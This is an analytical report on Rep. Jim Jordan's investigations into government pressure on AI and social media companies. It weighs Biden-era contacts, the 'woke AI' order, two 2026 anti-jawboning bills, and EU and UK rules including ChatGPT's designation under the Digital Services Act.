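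The Commerce Department also has copies of NIST's correspondence with the companies, and the Trump administration has controlled the department since January 2025. If a NIST official had threatened an AI company in writing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had strong reason to publish the message, but no such message is known. Emails from Biden's White House are harder to obtain because they went to the National Archives.

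### Google's letter of September 2025

Jordan's best-known success of 2025 came from a separate inquiry into Alphabet. He subpoenaed the company on 6 March, a week before the AI letters, about what is listed in the index as a "Censorship Campaign with Biden-Harris Administration". Alphabet's lawyers replied on 23 September, and Jordan announced that Google had felt pressure to censor Americans, according to MLex's *Google felt pressure to remove content under Biden* (2025).

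The admission was about YouTube and COVID-19, not AI models. In passages reprinted in Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025), the lawyers wrote that senior officials had made "repeated and sustained outreach" and had pressed the company to remove users' content that broke none of its rules. They added that the company "continued to develop and enforce its policies independently". Cheddar's *YouTube to start bringing back creators banned for misinformation* described the outreach as an attempt "to coerce" the company, but the lawyers wrote "pressed". Like Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, the lawyers' letter is good evidence of persistent pressure, but the reprinted passages mention no threat.

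Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, thought even this went too far. In a letter to YouTube's chief executive, Raskin (2025) wrote that the statement "reads like a coerced confession" and was "impossible to square" with the testimony of twenty Alphabet employees. He said none of them had described coercion or undue pressure, and lying to the committee would have been a crime, whereas Alphabet's letter was unsworn. He also noted that YouTube had settled a lawsuit by Trump for $24.5 million within days of sending the letter, and asked what the administration had promised or threatened.

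Raskin overstated the contradiction. Most of the questions he quoted were about coercion, which Alphabet's lawyers had not alleged, and several of the answers amounted to "Not that I can recall". An employee who wrote health policy might never have heard about a call from the White House to a lobbyist. Raskin's evidence about dates is more useful. One employee agreed that YouTube had removed roughly 200,000 videos by October 2020, and another agreed that the company had extended its COVID-19 rules to claims about vaccines that month. Trump was president then, so Biden officials can't have caused YouTube to adopt those rules, although they may have affected how it later applied them.

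The settlement's timing makes it reasonable to ask whether Alphabet was trying to please Trump, but Raskin offered no document connecting the settlement to the letter. He asked the company to provide its internal records by 13 November 2025, but as a member of the minority he couldn't subpoena them.

### The charge of inconsistency

In a letter to Jordan, Google's lawyers called it "unacceptable and wrong" for any government to try to dictate how the company moderates content. They also told him that YouTube would let creators return if it had banned them under rules it no longer had. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, argued that Jordan's subpoenas and demands were themselves an official's attempt to dictate moderation, and that Google had given in to them while condemning such attempts.

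He has a good case about YouTube. Cheddar reported that Jordan and other Republicans in Congress had pressed technology companies to reverse their moderation policies. YouTube then did something they wanted. When Facebook gave way under Biden for the sake of goodwill, Jordan treated it as coercion. By that standard, Google's reversal under a Republican government would count too.

Neither episode clearly amounts to coercion under the standard in *Vullo*. A company that withholds subpoenaed documents risks being held in contempt, whatever its moderation policy. Unlike the insurance regulator in *Vullo*, Jordan could not fine anyone or revoke a licence. He could put pressure on a company through hearings and legislation, as any committee chairman can.

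The charge is weaker against the sixteen AI letters, which sought records and didn't ask anyone to retrain a model. The letters could still have had a chilling effect, because a company that receives a demand for everything it has said about "harmful bias" can guess that the chairman dislikes research on it, particularly when his staff have just recommended a ban on federal funding for such research. It is unknown whether any of the sixteen companies cut back this work because of the letters.

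Jordan defends the letters as part of Congress's job. The Supreme Court has treated investigation as part of the power to legislate since *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), and a committee considering a law against jawboning needs to know how officials talk to companies. This is a sound answer to the claim that the letters were improper, but it is hard to reconcile with his staff's reasoning. If Biden's voluntary commitments were coercive because companies feared regulation, Jordan's letters were coercive too, since he was already issuing subpoenas.

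### The order on "woke AI"

Critics have a stronger example in a Trump administration policy, although Jordan did not write it. In July 2025 Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow "Unbiased AI Principles". According to Rep. Harriet Hageman's office, the principles require truthfulness, historical accuracy and objectivity, and rule out ideological manipulation "such as DEI agendas" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

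The order deals with the content of models' answers more directly than anything in Biden's Executive Order 14110. It also gives companies a financial reason to comply, since a developer whose model fails the test loses federal sales.

Defenders of the order usually argue that the government may choose what it buys. An agency that needs a reliable research assistant need not buy a model that depicts Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms, as Google's Gemini did in 2024. The order leaves companies free to sell any model they like to everyone else, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Biden's commitments, by contrast, concerned models offered to the public.

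This defence has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require organisations to adopt its view on prostitution as a condition of money for fighting HIV. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use that money to control what recipients say elsewhere. If a developer can satisfy the order by giving the government's copy of a model different instructions, the effect stays within the contract. If it has to retrain the model that everybody uses, the government's preferences also affect the answers the public gets. The order also lets the officials who award the contracts decide which answers are "objective".

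Some Republicans want to make the policy permanent. *H.R. 5315*, which Hageman introduced in the U.S. House in September 2025, would write the purchasing rule into law. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, describes a draft that would do the same and also require outside audits of AI systems to prevent discrimination based on political affiliation. The purchasing defence doesn't cover audits of products the government isn't buying.

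### The two bills of 2026

On 11 June 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills that would let people sue over federal pressure on AI companies. Hageman sponsored the Preventing AI Censorship Act in the House. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, sponsored the JAWBONE Act (Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression) in the Senate.

| | Preventing AI Censorship Act | JAWBONE Act |
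|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | AI providers | AI providers, online platforms and broadcasters |
| Forbidden conduct | Coercing, compelling, directing, inducing or encouraging | Coercing or attempting to coerce |
| Purpose of that conduct | Changing outputs, training data or access because of viewpoint; collecting prompts to penalise lawful expression | Changing or removing lawful expression, whatever its viewpoint |
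| Who could sue | Injured citizens | Anyone aggrieved, including companies, and state attorneys general |
| Public disclosure | None | A searchable website describing officials' requests |
| Latest known step | Referred to the House Judiciary Committee, 11 June 2026 | Approved by the Senate Commerce Committee, 16 September 2026 |

Rep. Harriet Hageman's bill grew directly out of the work of Jordan's staff. In an article supporting the bill, she relied on both of the staff's AI reports. Her office's announcement, *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), states that the December 2024 report "found" the administration "coercing developers to suppress content". That claim is stronger than the staff's evidence supports, and the announcement cites no documents obtained through the sixteen letters.

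The bill's main weakness is the word "encourage". *Vullo* lets officials persuade, but under this bill an employee who encouraged a developer to make a chatbot less hostile to one religion might face a lawsuit. The bill could also apply to the administration that Hageman supports. An official who told a supplier to remove progressive assumptions from its model would be directing it to alter output because of ideology, and her office's summary lists no exception for purchasing. Yet the same announcement cites the "woke AI" order with approval.

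The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), as introduced, follows the case law more closely. It defines coercion as taking, threatening or implying "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action". Courts would weigh several of the same factors as in *Vullo*, and whether the official had made clear that the message had no legal force. The bill exempts law enforcement and an agency's directions about its own official use of an AI system. The second exemption would probably protect instructions about the government's copy of a chatbot, but not a threat to cancel a contract if the developer didn't change the public version.

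The sponsors of the JAWBONE Act wrote it partly to avoid the problems that ended *Murthy*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The JAWBONE Act* (2026) explains that plaintiffs now struggle to show that officials, rather than the company, caused a removal, and that a case can become moot once the officials leave office. Under the bill, plaintiffs could sue over attempted coercion even if it failed, and could claim damages for past harm. They would no longer have to show, as the *Murthy* plaintiffs had to, that the same officials were likely to harm them again.

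The Senate bill from Wyden and Cruz attracted support that Jordan's investigations never had. Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026) reports that the ACLU and FIRE endorsed it and that Wyden was reacting to Trump officials' threats against broadcasters of late-night shows. Masnick, who rejects most of what Cruz says about the Biden years, called it "not bad" in Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026). The R Street Institute liked both this bill and Hageman's but objected to letting state attorneys general sue, since each party's officials could use that power against the other's appointees. It also wanted Hageman to find Democratic cosponsors and add a disclosure system like the Senate bill's.

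The Senate Commerce Committee approved the JAWBONE Act by 18 votes to 10, and the main dispute was over AI safety. Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the panel's senior Democrat, gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. No federal law sets standards for AI models, so the bill's exception for law enforcement might not apply, and she said the employee could be sued. Cruz disagreed but promised to work with her on the AI provisions. Cantwell's amendment, which she said would have taken AI providers out of the bill, failed by 15 votes to 13.

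Cantwell overstated the risk to someone who only asks, because the bill forbids coercion, not requests. But an employee of a department that also awards contracts could easily be seen as "implying" an "unfavorable" action, so a cautious one might not send the email. Agencies would also have to log many innocent requests about what models say, and summaries of the logs would be published. NIST, which Jordan's staff accused of helping to build the censorship system, would write the logging standards.

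Neither bill appears aimed at investigations like Jordan's. The JAWBONE Act covers agencies and officers or employees of the United States. It doesn't name members of Congress, and the Constitution already protects them from lawsuits over their legislative work.

Jordan has not publicly endorsed either bill, as far as is known. In March 2026, he and other Republican leaders welcomed Trump's legislative plan for AI. According to Hageman's office, the plan asked Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers and to give Americans a way to seek redress. Jordan chairs the committee that received Hageman's bill, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists no action on it after the referral. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, when Jordan's chairmanship also ends.

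## The subpoenas over European and British rules

Jordan's letters to the sixteen AI companies dealt mainly with pressure from Washington, although he also asked about foreign governments. A separate inquiry, which has produced far more documents, deals only with foreign pressure. Its central claim is that a European law can restrict what Americans read and write online because the large platforms apply one set of rules worldwide.

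Jordan set out this argument in a letter to X on 26 February 2025 (House Judiciary Committee, 2025). He wrote that if companies have a single global policy, the most restrictive laws "may set de facto global censorship standards". He cited Dawn Nunziato, an American law professor who had predicted in 2023 that platforms would probably rewrite their worldwide terms to satisfy the EU. Scholars call this kind of influence the "Brussels effect".

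Meta and YouTube describe their main rules as global, but platforms also block posts in a single country when only that country's law forbids them. When Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025, it kept the programme in Europe. Each case therefore depends on whether a foreign demand changed the rules for everyone or only what people in one country could see.

### What the three laws require

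The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, requires online services to handle reports of illegal content and, when they remove a post, to give the user reasons and a right of appeal. Other EU and national laws define what is illegal. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create. These include harm to elections and civic debate, and under the Act's preamble, companies should also consider legal but misleading content. A company may respond by tightening its terms of service, so the DSA can lead to the removal of lawful posts even though no clause orders it.

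| Law | Main duties relevant to speech | Maximum fine | Chatbots covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Handle reports of illegal content; the largest services must also reduce systemic risks | 6% of worldwide revenue | ChatGPT, as a search engine |
| EU AI Act | Document general-purpose models; reduce systemic risks from the most powerful ones | For these models, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Models behind most general chatbots sold in the EU |
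| UK Online Safety Act | Tackle illegal content; protect children from harmful content | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | Those that search several websites or let users share answers with each other, according to the regulator, Ofcom, in November 2024 |

In his letter to X, Jordan wrote that the EU and UK laws require companies to censor "disinformation" and "harmful content". This is mostly wrong for British adults. In 2022, ministers dropped planned duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults from the bill that became the Online Safety Act. The Act also limits companies' safety duties to their services in the UK.

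*Censorship's Next Frontier*, the staff report of December 2024, had already pointed out that the AI Act lets officials ban models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that breaks the rules or poses a serious systemic risk. The Act's preamble counts the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the possible risks, so an official could conceivably use this power against a model's opinions. But the duties on such models did not begin until August 2025, so the report had no example to cite. Of the four risks that the Commission's July 2025 code of practice lists for developers to assess, only harmful manipulation is close to ordinary political speech. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and cyberattacks.

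In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Americans could still use it. During the dispute, OpenAI gave users everywhere a new way to keep their chats out of training, which fits the idea of a Brussels effect, but this privacy setting did not restrict what the model could say.

The staff also claimed that Biden officials wanted to import Europe's approach. Jordan's letter to X describes their evidence as "close working relationships" between the administration and the EU on AI regulation. The two sides did agree in December 2022 on a joint plan to develop shared terms and measurements for trustworthy AI. But two months earlier, American officials had been urging the EU to narrow its draft AI Act. Biden's executive order also gave no agency the power to recall a model. Co-operation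 on definitions could have led to similar rules later, but it isn't evidence that the administration wanted to copy the Act.

### From Breton's letter to the subpoenas

The inquiry began with the clearest example of foreign pressure that Jordan has found. On 12 August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner in charge of enforcing the DSA, wrote to Musk. He warned of "spillovers" into the EU and said he would make full use of his powers. Breton had authority over X and hinted at using it, so a similar letter from an American regulator about a candidate's interview would have come close to what the Supreme Court condemned in *Vullo*.

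The interview went ahead, and the Commission said that Breton had not cleared the letter with its president, Ursula von der Leyen. He resigned the next month. *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), a report by Jordan's staff on the House Judiciary Committee, places the resignation after "the Committee's engagement with Breton", which could suggest that the committee played a part in it. The report also notes that he left under pressure from von der Leyen, and it offers no evidence that Jordan's letters contributed.

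Jordan subpoenaed Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X in February 2025, and Reddit that April. He wanted their communications with foreign governments about content moderation since 2020, along with any new ones as they arrived. Some of the companies may have welcomed the subpoenas. The House Judiciary Committee explained in *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025) that it needed them so that companies could disclose documents "without interference by foreign governments".

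### What the documents show

The main evidence in the staff's July 2025 report is the agenda for a workshop the Commission held in Brussels on 7 May 2025. About 200 people from platforms, national regulators, campaign groups and universities attended. The staff say the agenda proves that regulators expect platforms to change their worldwide terms. As they quote it, the Commission asked how platforms "should . . . review and update terms and conditions" in light of the risks they had found.

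The full question, reproduced in the report's appendix, begins "What processes should platform Delta have in place" and is about how Delta, a fictional company, would keep its terms up to date. It doesn't mention worldwide terms. Two other questions in the list are about how Delta could take account of regional and linguistic differences and how it could assess the risk of removing posts by mistake. The agenda doesn't show any platform changing its terms for everyone after such a workshop, though a platform with one set of terms might well do so.

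The staff have better evidence of the Commission's attitude to political speech. They report that one exercise classed the comment "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech, and note that Kamala Harris, Elizabeth Warren and Trump have all used similar words. The exercise also described the comment as "coded language", which implies that its meaning depended on the fictional posts around it. Even so, it is reasonable to worry that platforms facing large fines could learn from the exercise to remove such comments in Europe when in doubt.

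The staff also quote Access Now, a digital rights group, as calling at the workshop for the removal of "everything that can be considered as hateful and harmful". The words come from a platform employee's summary of the group's argument. The summary may be accurate, but the opinion is a campaign group's, not a regulator's demand.

The report's other main evidence is a set of three requests from national authorities to remove posts.

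| Request | Post | Outside the requesting country |
|---|---|---|
| French police to X, June 2023 | A US-based account's satire linking a refugee's knife attack to immigration policy | The platform refused to remove it |
| A Polish state institute to TikTok, November 2024 | A claim that electric cars are neither ecological nor economical | The platform refused to remove it |
| German authorities to X, December 2024 | A German user's call to deport a Syrian family reported to have committed 110 offences | No longer online, for unknown reasons |

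The Polish request is hard to defend, since the post as quoted expresses an ordinary opinion about cars. But the staff concede that in the French and Polish cases "Americans' speech rights were not violated". The French request also came before August 2023, when the DSA's obligations for X began, so it isn't evidence of how officials use the law.

The staff add that the EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that EU law allows national courts to order the removal of content worldwide. Worldwide removal is therefore a real risk, although the staff acknowledge that such orders "have not been common". The DSA, which came later, requires authorities to limit each order's territorial reach to what is strictly necessary.

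On 3 February 2026 the staff published the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), which makes the larger claim that Europe has spent a decade trying to censor the global internet. The House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) says that the Commission had held more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020 and had successfully pressed major platforms to change their global rules.

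The first report lacked an example of a changed global rule, which would be much better evidence than a workshop question. But the staff need more than a meeting followed by a new rule to prove that the Commission caused the change, because platforms also revise their policies to please advertisers, users and other governments. Meta loosened its worldwide rules on immigration and gender in January 2025, while the DSA was fully in force, so the law doesn't dictate every global policy.

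The Commission's first fine under the DSA also fits the censorship charge poorly. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. None of these was a failure to remove posts. Jahangir and Jackson (2026) write in *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe’s Digital Regulations?* that Jordan's committee leaked the Commission's reasoning and distorted it to allege censorship.

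### The replies from Europe and from scholars

Henna Virkkunen, who succeeded Breton, answered Jordan in February 2025 in a letter that his staff reproduced. She wrote that the DSA "applies exclusively within the European Union", does not require platforms to remove lawful speech and gives users new rights to challenge removals. These points describe the law correctly, but they don't address what happens when a company adopts one policy for everyone. She also went too far in writing that the DSA "does not regulate speech", because a law that makes companies reduce risks to civic debate affects speech even if companies can choose how to reduce them.

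Jordan returned to this exchange in a March 2026 letter to TikTok, writing that the Commission had "failed to offer a rebuttal" to his evidence (House Judiciary Committee, 2026). Virkkunen couldn't have rebutted that evidence in her letter, since she wrote it before his staff had published any of the documents, but she did rebut his reading of the law.

The British government's position is similar. On 27 February 2025 Jordan wrote to Keir Starmer, the prime minister, about the subpoenas. At the White House the same day, Vice President JD Vance raised British restrictions on speech, and Starmer replied that Britain did not want to reach across to American citizens and didn't do so. But the Online Safety Act does apply to American companies with British users. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan could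 avoid British rules by blocking British visitors, and Americans would still see the same posts. Still, an American company with no British office may reasonably object to the fine.

Independent scholars disagree about the DSA. Nunziato's prediction supports Jordan, although she made it before anyone could observe the law's full effects. Martin Husovec, a law professor at the London School of Economics whom the staff cite on another point, argued in 2024 that the Commission may not use the DSA to ban content that legislators have left legal. The House Judiciary Committee's *Europe’s Threat to American Speech and Innovation* (2025) lists four witnesses for the September 2025 hearing, including David Kaye, a former UN expert on free expression; Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK; and a lawyer from Alliance Defending Freedom International, a conservative Christian group. Kaye later told Jahangir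 and Jackson that Jordan had promoted a "false narrative" of European rules censoring Americans.

Kaye's judgement is fair for the cases in the July 2025 report. It is too broad if it means that the DSA could not affect Americans, because Breton tried to influence how X handled an American interview.

### The subpoena to OpenAI

On 5 November 2025 Jordan extended the inquiry to OpenAI. He demanded its communications with foreign governments about content moderation decisions, according to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025). In a letter to Sam Altman, he expressed concern about rules in the EU, the UK and Brazil, and repeated his argument that platforms' own policies are "generally global in scope", according to Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025).

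Jordan justified the subpoena partly on the grounds that the DSA treats ChatGPT as a "very large online platform", according to MLex's summary of his letter. The Commission had not yet designated ChatGPT as one, although OpenAI had reported enough European users to qualify. Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament on 2 February 2026 that the procedure was still open, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026).

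The decision came on 31 August 2026, almost ten months after the subpoena, and put ChatGPT in a different category, "Very Large Online Search Engine", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision could have far-reaching effects on AI companies' products. They expect many of the questions it raises to be answered only once the Commission's supervision is under way.

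Platforms and search engines must both assess and reduce systemic risks, so the difference between them matters little here. When Jordan issued the subpoena, these duties did not yet apply to ChatGPT, so the Commission could not have fined OpenAI for neglecting them. But he correctly anticipated that the EU would soon supervise a chatbot under a law written for social media and search.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. If it decides that ChatGPT's answers about elections pose a risk, it could add instructions or filters for European users only, which would not change the answers Americans get. It could also retrain the model that everyone uses, in which case Jordan's argument about global policies would apply. OpenAI already treats regions differently in some ways. It launched its Sora video generator in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU and UK about eleven weeks later,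 though withholding a product from a region is easier than maintaining different answers for it.

So far the inquiry's findings are all about social media. The July 2025 report mentions AI only in passing, for example in workshop questions about deepfakes and a remark about voluntary codes under the AI Act. The committee's public summaries of the sequel also describe social media platforms. The committee has announced no findings from OpenAI's documents, and it has not publicly shown any case in which a foreign government changed an AI model's answers to Americans.

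### Disappearing messages and the end of the inquiry

On 16 March 2026 Jordan wrote to ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to remind them that the subpoenas were still in force. Nine were the companies he had subpoenaed by April 2025, except that xAI, which had bought X in March 2025, replaced X. The tenth was OpenAI. The list suggests that he had not begun a separate investigation of AI developers.

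Jordan was concerned by a press report about Prabhat Agarwal, who leads the European Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act. According to the House Judiciary Committee, Agarwal had told other regulators that colleagues were moving from email to an encrypted app and setting messages to delete automatically. Jordan told the companies to preserve and hand over such messages. The subpoenas bind the companies but not European officials, so a message that is deleted before a company saves it may be lost.

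Jordan takes the deletions as a sign that the Commission is hiding censorship, but officials also had reason to fear for themselves. One of the committee's reports included unredacted correspondence identifying nearly 30 EU officials and members of campaign groups, according to Jahangir and Jackson. In December 2025 the State Department had barred Breton and four campaigners from the United States, including the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that Jordan's staff had criticised that July. Fear of a visa ban may explain the deletions but doesn't excuse them, because Europeans also need records of what their regulators ask companies to do.

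Jordan kept adding countries and topics. According to the House Judiciary Committee's list of letters, he wrote to Australia's online safety commissioner in November 2025, and in July 2026 he asked a British official for a briefing on a proposal that he said would force American social media to display "government-approved news sources". Neither entry mentions AI models.

The subpoenas will lapse with this Congress in January 2027. Kaye told Jahangir and Jackson that Jamie Raskin, who has opposed the inquiry throughout, is due to take over the committee. OpenAI's new duties under the DSA begin the same month, so the committee's demand for the company's correspondence with the EU will expire as the European Commission starts to supervise how ChatGPT handles risks to elections and civic debate.
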